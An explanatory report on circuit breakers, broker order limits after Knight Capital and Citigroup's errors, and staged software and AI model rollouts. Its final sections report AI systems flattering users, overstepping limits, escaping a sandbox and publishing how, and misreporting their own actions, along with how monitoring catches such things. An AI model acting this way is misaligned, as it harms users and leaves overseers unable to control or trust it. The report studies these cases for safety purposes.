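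The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. Its breaker closes the market until the end of the day, like China's 7% threshold, while a 7% fall in the United States stops trading for only 15 minutes. A short halt leaves investors stuck for less time, so its pull on prices should be much weaker. The model also lets the dividend fall by any amount during a closure, so the optimist has to repay his whole loan. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which the dividend moves in 500 small steps, so that the worst possible loss is known and the optimist can keep part of the loan. The results were similar when the optimist held 30% or 60% of the wealth. At 90%, the share in their main calculations, the breaker instead raised prices and reduced volatility.

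Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, derive the magnet effect from a different model. They propose triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which weakens the effect in their calculations.

The prediction is hard to test in real markets because market-wide halts are rare. Chen and colleagues instead used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that as the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold, as the model predicts. But a market down 6% is usually reacting to alarming news, which would raise volatility with or without a breaker. Sifat and Mohamad found mixed results across earlier studies, most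 of which had to use individual shares or futures contracts. Many of those studies relied on daily prices, which cannot show what traders do in the minutes before a halt.

### The four halts of March 2020

As COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020. The exchanges formed a working group to study the halts, with advisers from trading firms and fund managers. Its findings appear in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which gives these times and price changes:

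| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading each time, and every S&P 500 company reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The working group also concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that quoted prices swung less after trading resumed. For ordinary shares, the swings settled at about the same level as on other turbulent days that spring, still well above January's.

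The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, came to a similar view from detailed trading data in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Share prices steadied after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The federation also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect implies. Both studies come from organizations whose members run the breakers, though the federation did report one drawback: firms were more reluctant to offer to buy and sell after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

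In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, Kodres, an economist at MIT, interpreted the same four days differently. She observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, and took this as a sign of the magnet effect. She thought the halts slowed the fall but did not stop it. In her view, even a pause that calms no one gives exchanges time to process trades and gives clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade pay, time to check their members' finances and collect more collateral.

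The March 2020 halts provide very little data on how prices behave as they approach the threshold. On March 16 the halt began one second after the market opened, and on March 9 and 12 it began within six minutes. March 18 was the only day when the market fell gradually to the threshold during normal trading. The working group argues against a magnet effect because prices kept falling past the 7% threshold after the market reopened, which it takes to mean that 7% had no special pull. But that is weak evidence about the minutes before the halt, when the effect should occur. The group's other evidence is more relevant, but it comes from only one day, March 11, when the index fell 6.07% and turned back without reaching the threshold.

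To judge whether the halts helped, economists need to know what prices would have done without them. A market-wide halt stops all US shares at once, leaving no similar share trading normally for comparison. Earlier crashes offer few comparisons either, because the S&P 500 has fallen 7% or more from the previous close on only 16 days since 1962, including the four days with halts in March 2020. The first 15 minutes of trading are usually the most volatile, and three of the halts covered most of that period, so the market would probably have been calmer afterwards anyway. Governments and central banks were also announcing emergency measures that month. On March 17, for example, the Federal Reserve announced a new lending program, and the index rose 6%.

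*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses this with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change around a halt with the change in a comparison group. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The halts may therefore have brought in buyers, as their designers intended, while making the restart rougher. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index neared the threshold in March 2020, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

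The exchanges kept the thresholds, and the SEC made the rules permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). After a 15-minute halt, E-mini futures now resume trading five minutes before shares, so that investors have a price to guide them when shares reopen. The exchanges also widened the overnight limit on the E-mini, which had stopped trading before three of the four halts, from 5% to 7%.

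### Losses spread over many days

The US circuit breaker measures each day's fall from the previous day's close. An index could therefore lose 6.9% a day for five days, or 30% in total, without reaching the first threshold. A fall of 20% in one day halts trading only until the next morning, when losses can resume. In early 2020 the market fell by about 33% from its peak, although no single day's fall reached the 13% threshold.

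The crash of 1987 provides similar evidence. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, some of the largest cumulative losses were in countries with strict breakers, such as France, Switzerland and Israel. Very large total losses can therefore occur even with strict breakers, though a handful of countries is too small a sample to establish that the breakers made the losses larger.

The sell-off in AI shares in late 2026 mostly stayed below the thresholds for trading halts. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on November 5, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, fell 5.5% and closed nearly 12% below its October 6 record. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2.5 trillion in value that day. An index of chip makers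 fell by as much as 11.2% (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026), but the market-wide breaker does not follow that index. Nvidia fell 9%, and a share can lose that much in a day without a pause because the price bands on individual shares move with the market. On November 25 the Nasdaq 100 again fell by more than 4%, in what *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (The Irish Times, 2026) called a weeks-long slide, and Xinhua reported another fall on December 4.

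A lower threshold would have stopped trading on some of these days, but investors would still have had the same reasons to sell. They doubted that spending on AI would pay off, and they expected the incoming Congress to slow data center construction. When investors have revised their view of what companies are worth, the size of the loss depends on the new valuation, and a halt affects only how quickly prices reach it.

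### Trading outside the halt

A halt also stops trading only in the markets that apply it. Even in the coordinated US system, futures kept trading briefly after stocks stopped in March 2020. Stock exchanges halted automatically, but CME staff halted futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute in each of the four halts, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 futures contracts in that time. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that had reached the reporting system after the halts began.

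Cryptocurrency markets have no common halt. They trade around the clock on many separate exchanges, and Backpack Learn's *Circuit breakers*, a guide for crypto traders, describes chains of forced sales as the market's de facto control on volatility. Many exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money, and the exchange automatically sells a customer's holdings when the collateral runs low. If a trader puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of a token, a 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange sells shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price, which can push another customer below the minimum collateral and force another sale.

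A wave of these forced sales, known as liquidations, hit crypto exchanges on October 10, 2025. The US stock market's circuit breaker does not apply to crypto exchanges, and if one exchange had paused trading, the same tokens would have kept trading on others. Some exchanges slow their own liquidations or set price bands, but each limit applies only to the exchange that runs it.

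## Knight Capital in 2012 and limits on a single firm's orders

On the morning of August 1, 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a large US stock broker, made its order router trade 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight's customers had ordered almost none of those shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. US rules already required brokers to limit their own orders automatically, and Knight had several limits, but none stopped the router. Ten years later, a Citigroup trader in London entered a $444 billion sale by mistake. Automatic blocks stopped more than half of it, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

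Unlike a trading halt, a broker's own limits apply to its orders, so they can stop a faulty program before prices have moved.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with it in stages between July and November 2011. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. The rule ended naked access, a practice in which some of these brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity with no checks.

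The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders that appear erroneous because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

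The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why these checks must be automatic and run before an order reaches the market. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, because exposure builds up too quickly, and told brokers to count orders as they enter them. Some trading strategies cancel most of their orders, so a broker may count open orders at less than full value if it has a reasonable model of how many will be filled.

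The rule also covers a customer's total across exchanges. A broker that allows a customer $1 million across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it cannot then raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has not used the others.

The SEC let brokers set their own dollar thresholds. Its staff wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker should be prepared to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure.

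### The update to Knight's router

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The router, called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

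Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was full. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten, but without the count it would keep buying until someone intervened.

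Knight's developers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The flag had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code, which was safe only if every server had that code. From July 27 Knight installed it on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Live trading could not reveal the mistake during the gradual installation because the exchange's program had not yet started.

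### August 1, 2012

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

Once trading began, seven servers processed the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. The SEC's order gives these totals:

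| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parent orders | 212 |
| Child orders | Millions |
| Executions (completed trades) | Over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Net long position (bought more than sold) | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Net short position (sold more than bought) | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Final loss | More than $460 million |

Knight's loss was about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. The router completed roughly 1,500 trades a second, and Knight's unwanted positions, long and short together, grew by about $148 million a minute. The loss per minute is only an average, because the final loss also depended on what happened to the positions after the router stopped.

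Knight's trading also changed the prices other investors got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. They uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which caused incoming orders with the reused flag to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

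### Why Knight's limits did not stop the orders

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before SMARS, its order router. The 212 parent orders passed because they were genuine and small. SMARS generated the excess orders after the last effective check, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison would have caught the fault as soon as the child orders for one customer exceeded what that customer had asked for.

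SMARS had a price limit that prevented an order from trading more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market when the parent order arrived. The limit did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open for the opening auction, including all 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited the number of trades.

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on its "33 Account", which held shares that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account started to fill as soon as the surplus trades came in, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop new orders. The combined long and short positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

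Enforcement depended on people watching PMON, a program that displayed positions after trades had gone through. PMON did not show the limits, so viewers had to remember them, and it did not send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Senior staff noticed the large position at the open but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources.

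Whether the limit was connected to the router mattered more than how large the limit was. At $148 million a minute, positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that level might often have interrupted ordinary business, but a much looser one would still have helped. If Knight had set a firm-wide threshold of $500 million and the router had stopped automatically on reaching it, trading would have ended after about three and a half minutes. If the loss had still been 7% of the position, it would have been about $35 million.

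Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm against the Market Access Rule and concluded that it complied. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

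Knight had some warning from an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

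On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single order for many stocks. The order-entry screen had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth more than $7,600.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees conduct in UK markets, follows the basket through the bank's systems:

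| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | | $58 million |
| Entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

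Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, on any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. It also had soft blocks, which were warnings the trader could dismiss. The system listed 711 messages in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 of the messages were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down.

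One of those warnings was based on the right quantity, the value of the whole basket, with a threshold of $100 million. But a data feed was down, so the message showed only that the system could not find the value. The same outage affected the figure the trader used to check the basket, which read minus 58 million and so looked right. A second window then showed the correct total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

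A warning leaves the decision with the person who has just made the mistake and probably still believes the order is correct. Frequent false warnings make this worse. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, a trader told the bank that these pop-ups often appeared because of problems with data and price limits. In August 2020, internal auditors had reported that managers did not monitor how traders used overrides.

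The hard blocks worked, but they applied to each stock separately. With a $2 billion limit on each of 349 stocks, the dollar limit alone would have allowed a basket of $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the value of the whole basket, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have rejected the entire order.

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which slowed the damage. Further controls suspended orders as the selling went on. One suspended the order for a stock if its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it, and the control suspended only eight orders.

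Citigroup's monitoring staff did not stop the sale. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts the team should have received, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the sale ended. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9:07 a.m. and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after selling began. A European share index had fallen just over 4% within the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

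The blocks cut the amount at risk by more than 90%, but the final loss still depended on when the trader looked at another screen. No control had suspended $24.6 billion of the orders, and the algorithm could still have sold most of them when the trader looked.

A hard block can stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup staff asked for one check in the bank's order router to be switched off because another system already performed it. A software bug also disabled the control on duplicate orders, along with checks on volume and price. That May the router sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock and generated 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. At that rate, this would have taken about half an hour. The exchange discovered the problem. Citigroup's monitors received no alerts because the control that should have triggered them was disabled.

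### Where to set a block

An automatic block on orders is ineffective if its limit is set too high. The SEC (2016) fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million after the firm's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed up to 5 million shares in a single order, or about 63 days of trading. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* notes that these limits were hard blocks.

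After its own error, Citigroup extended its block on baskets over $4 billion to London and lowered the limit on each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit would stop another $444 billion sale. But it is nearly 70 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell, so a basket entered at ten times its intended size could still pass.

Firms have reasons to leave room in their risk limits. In the sell-off of August 24, 2015, some market makers reached the limits that the Market Access Rule requires and could not offer to buy more until someone manually overrode the limits. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) list this among several reasons buyers were scarce that morning. Safeguards for individual firms had also reduced the number of buyers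 during the flash crash.

A block on order size can also cause a loss if it stops only part of a transaction. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from a competitor to the bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup staff noticed only the purchase's rejection in time. They split the purchase in two to get under the limit, and the first part, for 2 million shares, went through with no sale to offset it. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

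Traders may also be able to change the limits that apply to them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the approval that bank policy required, including 31 times when they raised it. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still finds firms that set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds or cannot document why they chose them.

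## Staged rollouts, from the CrowdStrike update to AI model releases

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers and crashed an estimated 8.5 million of them. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing before they could receive the correction. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but sent files of this kind to all customers at once. AI companies also release models in stages, though faults in a model can be harder to spot than a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small group of users, released it to everyone, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited a powerful model to selected organizations, and OpenAI cancelled a release after internal tests.

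The limits at Knight and Citigroup applied to the orders one firm could send. A staged rollout limits how many copies of a program can fail before anyone notices a failure.

### How large a first stage must be

Suppose a company installs an update on *n* machines and waits before going further. A fault in the update, however bad, can break at most *n* machines during the wait. The remaining machines are safe only if the fault shows up among the first *n* and someone notices it.

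If a fault strikes a share *p* of machines at random, each machine escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one machine fails and reveals the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault strikes 1 machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing at least one failure. A stage of 10,000 machines averages one failure, but the chance of seeing any is 63%, because some stages have two or three and others have none. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 machines, or 3/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the fault strikes a given machine.

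| Share of machines the fault strikes | Chance that 1,000 machines reveal it | Chance that 10,000 machines reveal it | Failures if 10 million machines get the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | Nearly 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 100 |

The faults most likely to get through a first stage are also the ones that break the fewest machines. If a fault breaks each machine with probability *p*, a release to 10 million machines with a first stage of 1,000 causes an average of 10,000,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ later failures. This average peaks at about 3,700, when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. A first stage of 10,000 machines lowers the peak to about 370. A single release can do worse than average. A fault that breaks 1 machine in 1,000 gets through the smaller first stage 37% of the time and then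 breaks about 10,000 machines.

The calculation assumes that the first machines resemble the rest. If a company tries an update on its own staff's new laptops, and the fault affects only computers with an old printer driver, testing more of those laptops will not reveal it. The calculation also assumes that someone will recognize the failure. If 1 machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, a stage of 10,000 machines already has about ten crashes a day, and one more caused by the update will not stand out.

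A staged rollout can also miss a fault that takes too long to appear. Suppose the first 1,000 machines get an update on Monday and the rest get it on Friday, and the update slowly fills each machine's disk until it crashes after seven days. Nothing fails before Friday, so the remaining machines get the faulty update too. The first machines crash the following Monday, which still gives the company four days to repair the others. A fault triggered by a calendar date or a new kind of input gives no such warning, because it can strike every machine at once. Knight's gradual server update failed to reveal its mistake for the same reason.

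### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early in startup to catch malicious software that also starts early. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first kind, new versions of the program, went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, called Rapid Response Content, consisted of data files listing patterns of behavior for the program to look for. CrowdStrike released these files without stages so that it could react quickly to new attacks.

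A separate program, the Content Validator, checked each file before release. CrowdStrike also relied on earlier files having worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that the validator had taken the place of tests on actual machines.

The fault had been on customers' computers since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new feature for detecting attacks that use named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as a file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, because the program then never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard there, as did the first files it sent to customers, in March and April.

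The faulty code had therefore passed through a staged release and been in use for 20 weeks. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific match on the 21st input. The file passed validation because the validator was written for a program that supplied all 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a value past the end of its input list, and Windows crashed.

The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. TechTarget quotes Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million machines were affected, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Microsoft said this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the percentage is a poor measure of the harm. The outage stopped airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, the kind of organizations that buy this security software.

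CrowdStrike's correction reached only computers that could stay online long enough to download it. For machines that kept crashing first, CrowdStrike (2024) gave customers a workaround in a statement during the outage, but someone had to carry it out on each machine. If each repair took 15 minutes, a company with 4,000 crashed computers would need 1,000 hours of work. By July 29, ten days after the faulty update, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

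Staging this file would have worked well because almost every machine that had a recent version of Falcon and received the file was liable to crash the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe. Releasing it to ten machines would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. With a first stage of 1,000 machines, at most 1,000 would have crashed. The file's purpose was to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done customers little harm. Delay would matter more for a file that blocks an attack already under way.

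CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group first, then to larger groups in turn. After each step it waits to collect data on how the machines are running, and it withdraws the file if problems appear. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these files. Before, they could choose a version of the program, but that choice did not control these files. The company also corrected the number of inputs and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. If that length check had existed in July, the file would not have crashed Windows even if it had gone to everyone at once.

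### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, caused a fault that was harder to recognize than a crash, because test users seem to have enjoyed it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

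OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it appeared to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good.

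The A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. This update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so more flattery could look like an improvement.

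A larger test group would have made the mistake more likely. If 55% of users prefer a flattering model, a majority will prefer it in about four out of five tests on 100 people, and in almost every test on 10,000.

OpenAI began rolling out the model on Thursday, April 24, and everyone had it by the end of Friday. The company then spent two days monitoring how people used it. If OpenAI had held the release at 1% of users over the weekend, about 5 million people would have been exposed instead of 500 million, though the problem might also have taken longer to surface because fewer people would have complained.

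By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Some users had the new model for about five days. They did not have to repair anything, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, but the rollback could not reverse decisions that people had already made with the model's encouragement. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies.

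Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for it. The company has since promised to add one, and to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback. It also said it would let concerns about a model's behavior, including deception, block a release even when other measurements look good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

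### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages, starting inside the company. The model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company tested an early version for 24 hours before letting most of its staff use it as an agent on internal systems. A small group ran about a dozen sets of checks, found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. Wider internal use began on February 24.

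The 24-hour window missed the most worrying behavior. Over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs, including other users' jobs, despite a specific warning to be careful. In another test, a simulated user told it to break out of a restricted computer and send a message. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

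Anthropic's explanation is that many of the worst behaviors were rare, that they tended to occur in long sessions that are hard to simulate, and that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work. The company's monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 2 of every million completions (individual outputs). Even at 2 per million, a first-stage test of 10,000 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would require about 1.5 million completions. Anthropic changed its training in response to the incidents and reports that the final version improved greatly. It plans to keep the 24-hour test and make it more realistic.

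The next stage was instead meant to give partners time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work, in a program called Project Glasswing. Its own safety policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic already knew that the model could help attackers, so it was not relying on the partners to discover the danger. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that access would go first to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of widely used open-source software.

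This kind of release stage works only if outsiders cannot get in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information in an earlier leak. They had reportedly not used it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

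The original restriction lasted about nine weeks. Anthropic first added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. On June 9 it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current public model, Fable 5.2, and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky uses, and only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has thus made the limited stage permanent for the most dangerous abilities, and the public's protection depends on how well the safeguards work.

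### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached any customers. The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on September 28. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

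These faults are related to what made the model useful. Beaumont (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. A customer who sees only the finished work may be pleased with a persistent agent and never learn that it went beyond its instructions. If the agent also misreports its actions, the customer's feedback will be even less reliable. An A/B test like the one in 2025 could therefore have favored GPT-6.1 Astra.

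Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making later models safer. The decision probably hurt the company less than it would have a year earlier, because it was releasing models so often. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month and two more models the week before.

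In both of OpenAI's cases, people decided whether the release went ahead. The company overruled its testers' doubts in 2025 and acted on its researchers' concerns in 2026. Software can hold a release at 1% of users automatically, but a threshold for moving to the next stage needs a measurement people trust. Crashes are simple to measure, but deception is harder because the model's own account of its actions may be false.

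A model can also cause harm inside the company while it is being withheld from customers. Mythos Preview shut down colleagues' jobs and posted on public websites before its release to any partner was announced. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain told reporters OpenAI wants its models to be safe both inside the company and once customers have them.

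### Harms that a small release cannot show

A release stage is much better at revealing faults that are common, appear quickly and are easy to recognize than harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI was already studying whether people become emotionally reliant on its models when it released the GPT-4o update, but that research was not part of its release checks. If such reliance takes months to develop, a test lasting a few days will not detect it, however many people take part.

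Some harm appears only at scale. A thousand crashed computers scattered across many companies are a nuisance, but an airline that loses all its check-in computers at once may have to cancel flights. A trading program may work well for the first ten firms, then cause share prices to crash when a thousand firms use it to sell the same shares. The first stage of a rollout would not reveal this risk, because each copy works as intended.

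The choice of early users also affects what a company can learn. Project Glasswing's partners wanted to fix security flaws, so Anthropic could learn little from them about how criminals would use Mythos Preview or try to get around its safeguards. Anthropic has to study misuse in other ways, such as paying outsiders to find weaknesses in the safeguards of its public models.

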